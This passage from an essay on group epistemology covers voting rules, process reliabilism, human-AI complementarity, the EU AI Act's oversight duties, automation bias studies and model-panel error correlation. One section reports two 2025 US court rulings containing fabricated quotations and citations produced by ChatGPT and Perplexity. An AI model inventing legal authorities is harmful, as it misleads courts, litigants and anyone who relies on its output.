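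Rich and Liu measured the benefit in a simulation of ten people guessing in sequence. If the third guesser goes by the total evidence, she is right 74% of the time. If she announces her own draw regardless, she is right 67% of the time, but the fifth to tenth guessers each gain two or three percentage points, for a total of 14 points compared with the seven she loses.

Rich and Liu compare this to cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish but both do better if neither is. Cooperation can be rational when the same people play repeatedly. If the ten guessers play many rounds in random order, each will be third about once for every six times she is in a later place that benefits. By the simulation's figures, a guesser who always announces her own draw when third would lose seven points once and gain 14 over the other six rounds, provided that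 the others did the same, so on this account the stubborn guesser isn't irrational.

They present this as one possible explanation among several, and do not show that the people in the experiments reasoned this way. If it is correct, it weakens the claim that irrational members made the group rational, but it does not change the gap between individual and collective accuracy. Anyone who scored the third guesser on her own accuracy would still mark her down by seven points for doing what helped the group most.

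The argument from coincidence is also weaker for groups that someone has designed. It would be odd if evolution or chance had given researchers different favourite theories in just the right proportions, but an engineer who sets up ten AI models can assign theories to them in those proportions.

Changing the rules could also remove the conflict. Cascades arise because people see each other's guesses but not each other's evidence. If everyone had to announce the ball they drew as well as their guess, the third guesser could help the others without making her own guess less accurate. The tenth guesser would know all ten draws and would be right about 86% of the time, compared with 79% in an ordinary cascade and 82% when the third guesser sacrifices her own accuracy.

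### The same evidence and different conclusions

All the cases so far involve members who disagree or hold different information. A more recent argument does not depend on either condition and starts from epistemic permissivism, the view that one body of evidence can make more than one conclusion rational. Permissivists often point out that people aim both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that one person may reasonably care more about avoiding errors than another does.

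Suppose the lender's three reviewers have shared everything they know about a suspicious payslip, and each puts the chance of forgery at 85%. Each reasonably regards 80% as enough for belief, so all three believe the payslip is forged. The lender's rules demand 95% before it concludes that a document is forged, which is also reasonable because its conclusions can ruin someone's credit. The lender therefore justifiably suspends judgement, although none of its reviewers does. This is a counterexample to summativism, which requires at least one member to hold the group's attitude with justification.

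Some philosophers reject the starting point because they think any body of evidence supports exactly one attitude. Others reply that the reviewers adopt the lender's standard while they are at work, and so suspend judgement in their official capacity. But a reviewer can knowingly follow the rules without changing her mind. The reply would also imply that, if she sat on the panel of a second lender with a threshold of 80%, she would have to believe that there was a forgery and suspend judgement about it at the same time.

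A better summativist answer is that the lender and its reviewers agree about the evidence. All of them put the chance at 85%, and they differ only over how high it must be before they commit to a conclusion. The divergence disappears if we judge the lender by its stated probabilities, but not if we judge it by its yes-or-no conclusions, which are usually what an applicant receives.

### Whether the group is an agent

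If a group can be inconsistent when its members are not, and can properly suspend judgment when they do not, it may be a thinker in its own right. Pettit and the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen have argued that some groups are. Pettit's evidence is that a group can monitor its own consistency. It keeps a record of its majority judgments and checks each new one against the record. When it finds a conflict, members vote on which judgment to revise, and then vote on that judgment again. If this fails, the group isolates the inconsistency or gives up on the question. Pettit holds that a group that does this is reasoning, much as a person does.

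Szigeti accepts that groups can be irrational even when their members are not, but he denies that explaining this requires a group agent. He argues that when Pettit's procedure exposes a conflict, each member has a reason of her own to reconsider her vote, because she cares about the group and wants it to function. Tollefsen says that the reasons to grant tenure may be reasons for the committee and not for any individual on it. Szigeti replies that, since Tollefsen and Pettit agree that groups act only through individuals, a reason that no individual has could not guide anyone's action.

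This disagreement matters little for judging a decision system, because both sides agree that standards of rationality apply to groups. It matters more for deciding who is responsible when something has gone wrong. *The Normative Standing of Group Agents* (2012) describes List and Pettit's moral conclusion that the law should give group agents both responsibilities and rights, though more limited rights than people have. Pettit worries that otherwise people could form a company to do harm and organize it so that none of them was fully to blame. Szigeti has the opposite worry, that individuals will hide behind the group, and would hold responsible those who set up the company for that purpose.

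Szigeti imagines a committee that discovers an inconsistency in its views but fails to remove it because no member will give way. He would blame the members, either equally or according to how good their reasons were for refusing. This is convincing when the members know about the conflict and could end it. If the lender's three reviewers were AI models and a program counted their votes, nobody might know about the conflict. On Szigeti's account, anyone who should have foreseen the problem when setting up the count would then be to blame, and if no one could have foreseen it, nobody would be.

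## The view that a system should be judged by its record

The lender can choose a voting rule for its three reviewers by checking which rule would have given the right verdict more often on past loans. It does not first have to decide whether the panel is an agent. On the third view, any decision system should be judged this way, by how often its conclusions are true. The qualities of the people and models inside the system matter only through their effect on that record.

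### Process reliabilism

The philosophical basis for this view is process reliabilism, which Goldman set out in 1979. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) introduces it with the example of Arthur, who justifiably believes two things from which a third follows. If he believes the third through wishful thinking, that belief is not justified, even though his evidence supports it. So justification depends on how a belief was formed. Wishful thinking and guesswork often produce false beliefs, while perception, memory and careful reasoning mostly produce true ones. Goldman did not say exactly what share of the beliefs a process produces must be true for them to be justified, though it must be well above half. The believer does not have to know that the process is reliable, which defenders of the fourth view find hard to accept.

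Reliability can mean the share of true beliefs that a process has actually produced, or its tendency to produce them across a suitable range of cases, including cases that have not yet come up. A new procedure that has been right ten times out of ten, perhaps by luck, is reliable in the first sense but may not be in the second. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, prefers the second meaning. A record is then evidence of reliability, and it can be misleading.

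Goldman (2004), in *Group Knowledge Versus Group Rationality*, applies the same test to groups, using the example of a weather bureau with five independent forecasters. Two are right about rain 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A majority vote would be right 87.7% of the time, so the bureau would do better to let one of the two experts decide alone. It would do better still to follow the experts when they agree and let the other three decide when they don't. The experts are both right 81% of the time and disagree 18% of the time, and a majority of the other three is right 64.8% of the time, so the bureau would be right about 92.7% of the time (0.81 + 0.18 × 0.648). List and Pettit's theorem assumes that a group treats its members alike. Goldman thinks this suits a democracy but not a group that aims to find the truth.

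His other example is the FBI before the attacks of 11 September 2001. As he tells it, agents in different field offices each knew that a terrorist suspect was taking flying lessons, but nobody in Washington put the reports together. The fault lay in how the bureau passed on and combined information, so it could have occurred even if the agents reasoned well and the bureau's conclusions were consistent. A test of consistency might therefore miss the failure, but a test of whether the bureau learned what it needed to know would detect it.

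Goldman's 2014 account of group justification is less purely about results, because it also considers whether the members' own beliefs are justified. Bernhard (2015) gives its two principles in *Can We Know?*. A group's belief is better justified the more of its members justifiably hold it and the fewer justifiably reject it, and the rule that combines their beliefs must tend to give true results when its inputs are sound. If all three of the lender's reviewers declare a payslip forged, two after phoning the employer and one because he dislikes the applicant, only the first two votes add to the lender's justification. Someone who judged the panel purely by its record would object to the third vote only if votes like it made the panel less accurate.

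Either way, judging a system by its record requires knowing the right answers. *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology* (2012) lists this among Goldman's own worries, since we often don't know which beliefs are true. The benefit-advance figures have this weakness because they are based on the assumption that the caseworker's verdict is correct.

### When a person and a model count as one process

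*Grounds for trust* (2019) adapted process reliabilism to computer simulations under the name computational reliabilism, and Durán has since extended the view to algorithms in general. The view is attractive because it lets people be justified in accepting an algorithm's output even if nobody can follow its internal workings, provided the algorithm is reliable for the task.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, apply this view to a person who works with an AI system. The process they evaluate consists of the person, the model and a protocol for consulting the model and reaching a final answer. A patient or regulator is justified in accepting that answer if the whole process is reliable for the task. The model need not be reliable on its own, because people who know it is weak may check its output carefully.

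The usual measure of success for such a team is complementarity. Let L be the loss, a measure of error on a given set of cases. The team achieves complementarity on those cases if

L(team) < min{L(person), L(model)}.

A person and an AI system achieve complementarity when their error together is lower than either's would be alone. If a dermatologist misclassifies 120 of 1,000 skin images, a model misclassifies 100 and the two together misclassify 70, they have achieved complementarity. If they misclassified 110 together, the model would have helped the dermatologist, but the clinic would have done better to use the model alone.

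### Four objections to complementarity as the sole standard

Ferrario and colleagues think that researchers ask too much of this measure. They object to its theory because the definition describes a result without explaining what causes it. One existing explanation is that people and models have different information and abilities. This is plausible but too general to explain how two conflicting answers become one better answer.

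Complementarity also can't guide a decision at the time, because calculating it requires the true answers, which aren't yet known. Even afterwards it is harder to measure than ordinary accuracy, because the clinic must record the answers the dermatologist and the model would each have given alone, as well as their joint answer.

Complementarity compares a team only with its own members, so a bad team can pass and an excellent one can fail. A person who is wrong 45% of the time and a model that is wrong 48% of the time achieve complementarity if they are wrong 44% of the time together. But if a model made no errors, no team could beat it, and a person who always followed its advice would fail the test despite making no errors. The measure also does not cover fairness, accountability, or how well the team copes with unfamiliar cases.

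Finally, the definition leaves out the size and cost of the gain. Ferrario and colleagues propose a net gain, Δ − λc, where Δ is the reduction in loss compared with the better of the two alone, c is the cost of working together, and λ is the smallest improvement per unit of cost that the institution considers worthwhile. In the skin example, Δ is 30 errors. If working together takes two extra minutes per image, c is 2,000 minutes. A clinic that wants at least one error avoided per hour of extra work has a λ of 1/60, and its net gain is 30 − 33.3, or about −3 errors, so the collaboration isn't worthwhile. A clinic that accepts one error avoided per two hours would have a net gain of about 13. Ferrario and colleagues expect λ to be high in hospitals, where interaction has a high cost, although the harm done by a medical error is a reason for a lower value.

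### Past success as one indicator among several

They solve this by treating past complementarity as one piece of evidence that a process is reliable. Complementarity is not necessary for reliability, as the perfect model shows, nor is it sufficient, since an untrained user may do well for a while with a model he doesn't understand. Treating it as evidence also makes it useful at the time of a decision, because the clinic can tell a patient how the process has performed so far, even if it doesn't know whether today's answer is an improvement.

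Computational reliabilism sorts the evidence that a system is reliable into three kinds of "reliability indicators", which are technical performance, fit with the standards of the field, and the institutional practices that keep a process reliable. In one of Ferrario and colleagues' examples, the only evidence is of technical performance. Jack, a mathematics student, uses an error-prone chatbot for his exercises. He asks it for alternative calculations and checks them against his textbook, catching many of the chatbot's mistakes and, with its help, some of his own. A classmate who copies Jack's answers has some reason to trust them, but would have more if anyone had properly tested the chatbot on mathematics.

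Durán argues for looking beyond performance using the example of a classifier that two computer scientists built in 2016 to identify criminals from their faces. The classifier, built with more than 1,850 identity photographs, scored 0.954 on a measure of how well it separated the two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had not just memorised the photographs. Durán still denies that its output could justify believing that someone is a criminal, because what counts as a crime depends on law and social conditions, not on the shape of a person's mouth.

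A strict defender of records might answer that the classifier would be reliable if it kept up its score on new photographs from many sources, whatever criminologists thought of it. On this view, the lack of any plausible connection between faces and crime is a reason to expect the score to fall. Truth remains the standard, and the other indicators help predict whether a record will continue. Durán seems to want more, since he also requires a connection to accepted science.

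Ferrario and colleagues turn the indicators into a checklist for organisations that use such teams. Its main items are these:

| Item | What the organisation should report |
|---|---|
| Scope | Intended uses, excluded cases, and conditions for abstaining or passing a case on |
| Protocol | How the person consults the model, and what happens when they disagree |
| Competence | Who may use the model, and what training and checks they receive |
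| Performance | Losses for the person, the model and the team, overall and by subgroup |
| Gain and cost | Size and stability of any complementarity, its cost, and the chosen λ |
| Validity | Why the target, labels and data suit the purpose of the decision |
| Uncertainty | When an uncertain prediction triggers human review |
| Updates | Versions, triggers for re-testing, and how users learn of changes |
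| Monitoring | Incident reports, audits, and who is responsible for what |

The DWP found that its advances model is three times more effective than random selection. This would fill only part of the performance row, because it doesn't include error rates for caseworkers working without the model or with it.

### Which cases belong to the record

Any single decision belongs to many classes of cases, and a system may be reliable in some and not in others. Philosophers call this the generality problem. In the standard example, Smith looks out his window on a sunny afternoon and believes there is a maple tree outside. The process that produced his belief could be described as perception, vision, or the recognition of maples in good light, and each has its own success rate.

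Whether a decision system counts as reliable can depend on the choice of reference class. Suppose the lender's reviewers now work with a model, and together they decide 940 of 1,000 applications correctly. They are right about 776 of the 800 from salaried applicants (97%) and 164 of the 200 from self-employed applicants (82%), but only 11 of the 20 from people who became self-employed within the past year (55%). If the lender requires 90% accuracy, the process that decided the application of a woman who started her business last spring is reliable when the class is all applicants, but unreliable when it is self-employed applicants or only the recently self-employed.

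One reliabilist reply is to count only features that affect how the process works, which include the light but not the colour of Smith's socks. James Beebe adds that the right class is the broadest one that no relevant feature would divide into parts with different success rates. On that rule, the lender should not judge the new business owner's case by the 94%. Critics reply that the rule may fail to pick out a single class, or may keep dividing until each class contains only right answers or only wrong ones, so that a process counts as reliable whenever its answer is right.

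Goldman later replied that the problem also arises outside theories of knowledge. Someone who watches a friend sink more than 80% of her basketball shots can conclude that her technique is reliable without being able to describe it exactly. This is fair, but it helps most when future cases resemble past ones. Durán mentions IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments and was successful in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis. Its American record gave hospitals elsewhere little reason to rely on it, though its disagreement with local doctors does not prove that it was wrong.

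The checklist's practical answer is to state the scope in advance and claim reliability only within it. But a narrow scope leaves fewer cases for estimating accuracy. If a system is right in 850 of 1,000 cases, its true accuracy is probably between about 83% and 87%. If it is right in 17 of 20, the observed rate is the same, but the range is about 62% to 97%. A narrow class fits the applicant better but gives a less precise estimate of how likely the system is to be right about her, so the lender has to compromise, and how far depends on how much a mistake would harm her.

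### Updates and changes of staff

A system's record also covers only a particular period. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the temporality problem and gives the example that weather forecasts are more reliable now than they were twenty years ago. An AI model can change much faster, because its developer can replace it overnight.

Software with a good record can fail in new conditions even if it hasn't changed. The European rocket Ariane 5 reused software modules that had worked on Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into a flight, the number for the rocket's horizontal velocity became too large for the format one module used to store it, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. Durán (2025, *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*) notes that the system had worked on all the Ariane 4 flights and in all the testing for Ariane 5. Engineers had not adequately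 checked whether the modules suited the new rocket's flight path.

Ferrario and colleagues define a process by its task, protocol and AI system, and allow different qualified people to carry it out. The record can therefore continue when staff change, if the newcomers have equivalent training, but on a strict reading every new model requires a new record. An organisation that started a new record each time would rarely have enough cases to judge the process. After 300 decisions without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%.

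They reply that reliability includes handling updates well. An organisation should label versions, tell users what has changed and set conditions that trigger re-testing, and if it doesn't, its old record counts for less. The lender can re-test a new model on last year's applications in an afternoon, but this won't show how its reviewers would have responded to the new model's advice. Until it runs a trial with the reviewers, it can only forecast their responses.

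### What an average can hide

A good overall record is compatible with bad treatment of a particular group. Here are the lender's errors again, with invented figures for how the reviewers and the model would have done separately:

| Applicants | Errors by reviewers alone | Errors by model alone | Errors together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried (800) | 70 | 40 | 24 |
| Self-employed (200) | 20 | 45 | 36 |
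| All (1,000) | 90 | 85 | 60 |

The team achieves complementarity overall, with 25 fewer errors than the model alone. But self-employed applicants would have been better off without the model, because the reviewers make 20 errors on their applications when working alone and 36 with the model's help. This could happen if the model had been trained mostly on salaried applicants and the reviewers trusted it equally for everyone.

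Ferrario and colleagues accept that the overall measure can hide such failures, so they require separate results for each relevant subgroup and regular audits. This works well in the example, because the lender could let the reviewers decide self-employed applications without the model, which would cut total errors from 60 to 44 and remove the disadvantage. But an organisation has to know which groups to check and hold data on them, and the DWP had no such data on race or disability.

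Sometimes no change of protocol will help everyone, and the organisation must choose between fewer errors overall and fewer errors for a small group. *Group Epistemic Value* (Dunn, 2022) describes Goldman's approach as judging practices by how well they promote total epistemic value across a community. On that approach, a large enough gain for the majority would outweigh any loss to the minority. Ferrario and colleagues avoid this by asking organisations to choose and defend a criterion of fairness, but the defence has to appeal to something other than the record.

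Rare but disastrous errors raise a similar difficulty. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that if a highly accurate face-recognition system identifies the wrong person as a criminal suspect, that one error can be reason enough to stop calling it reliable, even though its success rate has barely changed. Durán replies that such an error occurs when a reliability indicator was inadequate, incorrect or missing, so investigators should find out which and revise their assessment. An organisation can also give serious errors more weight when it calculates the loss. Either approach is better than counting all errors equally, but someone still has to decide how many missed suspects are as bad as one wrongful accusation.

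## The view that the people inside must be able to give reasons

Suppose the lender gets all of this right, and its process decides 94% of applications correctly without disadvantaging any group. A woman asks why it refused her application. If the reviewer can tell her that her accounts cover only five months, she can produce the other seven, but if he can say only that the process has a good record, she has nothing to dispute. The claimant whose landlord mistyped the address won the appeal in much the same way, by answering a specific objection.

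Defenders of the fourth view accept that reliability matters, but they think a decision system also needs people who understand its conclusions and can answer for them, however good its record is.

### Reflective knowledge and two duties

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, agrees with process reliabilists that knowledge requires reliable processes but asks for more. Following the philosopher Ernest Sosa, Hila distinguishes animal knowledge, which comes from reliable processes such as perception, from reflective knowledge, in which a person can also access the reasons for a belief and judge whether they are good.

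Nobody can have reflective knowledge of everything. A structural engineer uses equations she has never proved, and commuters cross her bridge without checking her calculations. Hila considers this reasonable as long as somebody has followed the proofs and somebody has checked the bridge, so the commuters' confidence is fully justified only at the level of the whole community. Under this arrangement, each person must apply the highest standards of reasoning to work within her own competence and keep assessing how reliable her sources are for everything else.

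Hila's main argument against settling for reliability is that reliability doesn't explain how knowledge improves. An engineer who knows the reasons for a safety margin can work out when a new material makes it too small, which she couldn't do if she knew only that bridges with this margin have stayed up. The Ariane 4 software had an excellent record, but it failed when engineers reused it on a new rocket.

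Hila argues that language models threaten this arrangement because people have less reason to work through a problem as the models get better at solving it. A clerk loses little by accepting one correct answer without thinking about it. If most clerks do this for years, the institution loses the people who could have noticed a wrong answer, and later models learn from material that nobody has checked. Hila offers no measurements to support this prediction, and acknowledges that a decline in reliable knowledge would give people a new incentive to reason for themselves.

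One premise of the argument, Hila's claim that models can only pass on what people have already reasoned through, is out of date. The leading model Khaitan and colleagues tested resolved about one in ten open research problems in mathematics. The two duties hold without this premise, because anyone who relies on a new proof still has to follow it or have good grounds for trusting whoever checked it.

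Hila proposes norms at three levels to protect these duties. Individuals would learn what a language model is and how to use one to understand a subject instead of just collecting answers. Institutions, including public libraries, would issue guidance and encourage people to disapprove of careless use. Binding rules would take the form of bans within organisations, limits built into the models, or legislation, which Hila would use cautiously.

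### Whether an accurate model is an expert

Some scholars argue that if an AI model predicts better than people do, people ought to defer to it as they would to an expert. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) rejects this argument because expertise requires understanding, and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. According to the paper, however, a person who successfully makes such a system part of her own thinking can form a "hybrid" agent with it, and this hybrid can be an expert. Any obligation to defer would then be to the person and the system together.

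The dispute is partly about the word "expert". A patient may have good reason to follow a model with an outstanding record, whether or not the model counts as an expert. Understanding matters more when she asks whether the record covers someone like her, or what new test result would change the advice. A model can generate fluent answers to these questions, but its explanation may have had no part in producing the advice. A doctor who understands the case can notice when the explanation doesn't fit. If the doctor just signs whatever the model produces, she adds no understanding, and it is hard to see how the doctor and the model together would be an expert.

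### Who answers when a group is wrong

People who can give reasons for a decision can also be held responsible for it, but in a group it is often unclear who should answer for what. *Responsibility in epistemic collaborations* (Palermos, 2022) considers teams whose members constantly respond to one another. If an experimenter hands over data with suspiciously weak peaks, the team's mathematician notices and alerts the physicist. Palermos argues that this mutual monitoring belongs to the team as a whole, and so does responsibility for its conclusions. He thinks a team can be responsible in this sense even if no member fully understands how the team works, as long as none has raised a concern. Hila would at least want somebody to understand each part of the work.

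A team's error can sometimes be traced to one member, who is then responsible for her part. But Palermos holds that the members' individual shares of responsibility never add up to the whole, because the error could spread only if the team's monitoring had also failed. He has a good practical reason to insist on this, since a team that only replaces the members who made a mistake leaves their successors free to repeat it. Still, "never" seems too strong, because a member who falsified data well enough to defeat every reasonable check might deserve all the blame.

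Palermos also considers the opposite position, that individual members bear no epistemic responsibility at all. On Wikipedia, anyone can post a false statement, and the site relies on other people to find and remove it, so perhaps the whole collaboration is responsible if the statement survives. He replies that members can be at fault in other ways. Someone who breaks a commitment that the group's work depends on lets the others down, and may also act immorally or breach a contract. So an employee who skips a check she agreed to do can be to blame even if her employer was foolish to rely on her alone.

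### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, turns part of this view into a legal duty. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include many of those that assess people's credit or eligibility for public benefits, or help courts research facts and law. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

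- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system produces
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene in its operation or stop it

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of this obliges the overseer to justify a decision to the person it affects. Article 86 comes closer to the fourth view, because in many high-risk cases it gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

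As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page notes that an amending law entered into force on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the EU AI Act's list of sensitive uses, such as credit and benefits, under the Act's amended *Article 113*. They start in August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

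### Whether overseers can do the job

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, doubts that rules of this kind can work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies require. He argues that the policies can also do harm, because an official who promises human oversight can more easily justify a faulty algorithm. When the algorithm goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the front-line worker who was supposed to catch the error rather than on the people who bought or built the system.

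Experiments on automation bias support his first point. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

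Training may not prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The half who saw a language model's ordinary advice on six cases scored about 85%, while the half who saw advice with deliberate errors in three of those cases scored about 73%. The trial was small and had no group working without advice, so it can't show how the doctors would have done alone. But the errors did affect the diagnoses of doctors who had learned to look for them. Article 14 requires overseers to be able to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness may offer little protection.

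Green would place the main duty on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the case and reject it. A defender of the fourth view can welcome this, since it also demands reasons from people who can be held to account. But these are reasons for adopting a system, and the woman whose loan the lender refused would still want to know why it refused her.

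### Two court orders that nobody had checked

Courts have long required what the fourth view recommends, because judges usually publish and sign their reasons for important rulings. In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings whose published reasons were partly fictitious. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals had refused the drug company CorMedix's request to dismiss a case in which shareholders accused it of lying about one of its products. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools and universities.

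Both failures began with a junior member of staff. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. Neals had banned such tools but had not put the ban in writing. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, another AI tool, to help draft the order from publicly available information on the case. The intern and the clerk were both competent to read the cited cases and check the quotations, and by not doing so they failed in the first of Hila's duties. They also failed in the second if they assumed that an AI tool was a reliable source of quotations.

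Both rulings contained serious errors. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reports that the New Jersey opinion misstated the outcomes of three earlier cases and attributed two statements to CorMedix or its chief executive that nobody alleged they had made. According to a letter from Grassley (2025), the senator who chairs the Judiciary Committee, the Mississippi order named organisations that were not parties to the case, misquoted the state law and cited declarations by four people who appear nowhere in the case.

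The next duty was the judge's, because a judge who signs a ruling takes responsibility for its reasons and can't do that properly without making sure that someone has verified them. The Washington Times (2025) reports that both judges signed the final rulings. Both told the courts' administrative office that their drafts normally go through several rounds of review, including citation checks, and that these two had skipped them. Neither explained in his letter who had placed the draft on the docket, the court's official file, or whether he had read it first. These cases are weak evidence of automation bias among reviewers because, by the judges' own accounts, the review never happened.

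A ruling on the docket can mislead people outside the case. The New Jersey opinion was there from 30 June to 23 July, and during that time lawyers for the plaintiffs in another shareholder lawsuit cited it to support their arguments. They were in some ways like commuters on a bridge, since a signed federal opinion is usually reliable. But looking up cases is part of a lawyer's job, and they could have found the errors by checking the three cases that the opinion misdescribed. Opposing lawyers found some of the errors, and the plaintiffs' lawyers said they would withdraw the citation.

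In both cases, lawyers on the losing side finally caught the errors. On 22 July, CorMedix's lawyers sent Neals a list of errors, and Mississippi's lawyers asked Wingate to correct his order. The plaintiffs who had won that order did not oppose the request. Neals withdrew his opinion the next day, and Wingate replaced his order the same day. The lawyers knew the cases, had a strong motive to read the rulings closely, and had specific names, quotations and citations to look up. If the judges had announced only who had won, nobody outside their offices could have found these errors.

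This check was good but incomplete. Vance and Bose (2025) report in *AI ruling?* that Wingate's corrected order still cited a 1974 appeal case that they could not find. The check also depended on well-informed opponents, and a decision to refuse someone a benefit advance has none unless she appeals and finds good advice.

Getting an explanation took longer. On 1 August, Wingate called the errors "clerical" and refused to say more. A month later, another judge in the same court ordered a lawyer to explain under oath how a brief came to cite non-existent authorities. Wingate and Neals gave their own accounts only in October, after Grassley had written to them. In his letter to Neals, Grassley (2025) complained that the replacement opinion did not mention the withdrawn one, but Neals quoted a footnote that mentioned it.

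Neals has since put his ban in writing and strengthened his review procedure. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft, with printed copies of all the cited cases attached. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) describes interim guidance, issued on 31 July, that advises court staff to verify everything an AI tool produces and reminds them that they are accountable for it. Wingate's printouts seem the most useful of these measures, because a clerk cannot print a case that doesn't exist. A written ban is clearer than a spoken one, but an intern who ignored the spoken ban might also ignore a written one. Each judge also took action over the staff member involved. On Palermos's argument, that would not have been enough on its own, because an unreviewed draft by somebody else could still have reached the docket.

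### The reply from the record

Someone who judges systems by their record can point out that both outcomes stood. On 19 August, Neals again refused to dismiss the case against CorMedix. The ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations* reports that Wingate noted neither side had asked him to dissolve or modify the Mississippi order. He later wrote that the errors did not affect the core legal reasoning or the judgment. If only outcomes count, proper checks would not have improved either court's record.

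A reliabilist can explain what went wrong without saying that anyone lacked understanding. A process that files unreviewed drafts with invented quotations will sooner or later produce wrong rulings, so it is unreliable even if it has been lucky twice. Courts could also count false statements in the published reasons as errors in their own right, since other people rely on those reasons. Part of the remedy could be a program that must match every citation and quotation to a real source before an opinion can be docketed, which would catch many such errors without understanding any law.

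The reliabilist can add that requiring reasons may reduce accuracy. Suppose a hospital can choose between a model that nobody can explain, which misdiagnoses 30 of every 1,000 patients, and one that its doctors can follow, which misdiagnoses 70. If the hospital chooses the second, it will misdiagnose 40 more patients per 1,000, and few of them would think an explanation made up for the error.

This reply is convincing when the truth comes out independently of the decision. A biopsy can show whether a diagnosis of cancer was right, and the next day's weather shows whether a forecast was. Courts and benefit offices rarely get such an answer. Neals's second ruling agreed with his first, but he made both, so the agreement is only weak evidence that either was correct. To find out how often such an institution is right, someone has to sample its cases and work out the answers from the evidence.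 She needs to understand the reasons for a good decision, and given what the experiments on automation bias found, she should reach her own answer before she sees the model's.

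## How much agreement among several models is worth

A second opinion is most useful when it comes from someone who does not share the first person's mistakes. An organisation that cannot easily check a model's answers may ask several models and follow the majority, and developers already use panels of models to grade other models' output. Whether the majority deserves more trust than one good model depends on how often the models are wrong together, which testing each model alone cannot show.

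### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. His theorem assumes that a question has two possible answers, that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the voters' mistakes are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake makes another's no more or less likely. Under these assumptions, the majority of an odd number of voters is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

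Suppose each voter is right 70% of the time. With three voters, all three are right in 34.3% of cases (0.7³) and exactly two are right in 44.1% (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right in 78%. With nine voters it is right in 90%, and with 25 in 98%. If each voter were right only 40% of the time, the majority of nine would be right in 27% of cases, which is worse than a single voter.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose 20% of cases mislead every voter, and on the rest each voter is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others. Each voter is still right 70% of the time overall (0.8 × 87.5%). But a majority of nine voters is right in only about 80% of cases, and adding more voters cannot raise that above 80%. Goldman's figures for the weather bureau and the earlier ones for the lender's panel are probably too optimistic, because they were calculated on the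 assumption that mistakes are independent.

### The effective number of votes

Error correlation measures how much two judges' mistakes fall on the same cases, beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 if one judge's mistakes don't help predict the other's, and 1 if the two are always wrong on the same cases. We can use it to calculate how many independent votes the judges' agreement is worth.

Score each judge 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and let σ² be the variance of that score across cases. Let r be the average correlation between two judges' scores. The total score of k judges has a variance made up of k terms of σ², one for each judge, and k(k − 1) terms of rσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by k² gives the variance of their average score:

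σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

For n independent judges, r is zero and the variance is σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula comes from survey research, where Leslie Kish used it to account for similarities among people in the same sample. It counts nine uncorrelated judges as nine votes and nine identical judges as one. As the panel grows, the effective number of votes, n, approaches 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.4 a thousand judges would count as no more than two and a half votes. The formula describes how much random scatter the panel averages away, but it doesn't give the majority's accuracy, which also depends on how good the judges are.

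### Nine judges worth about two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In two of the three datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the models read a pair of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations. Each dataset supplied 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. Kohli counted the most common human label as the right answer.

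| Dataset | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best judge's accuracy | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
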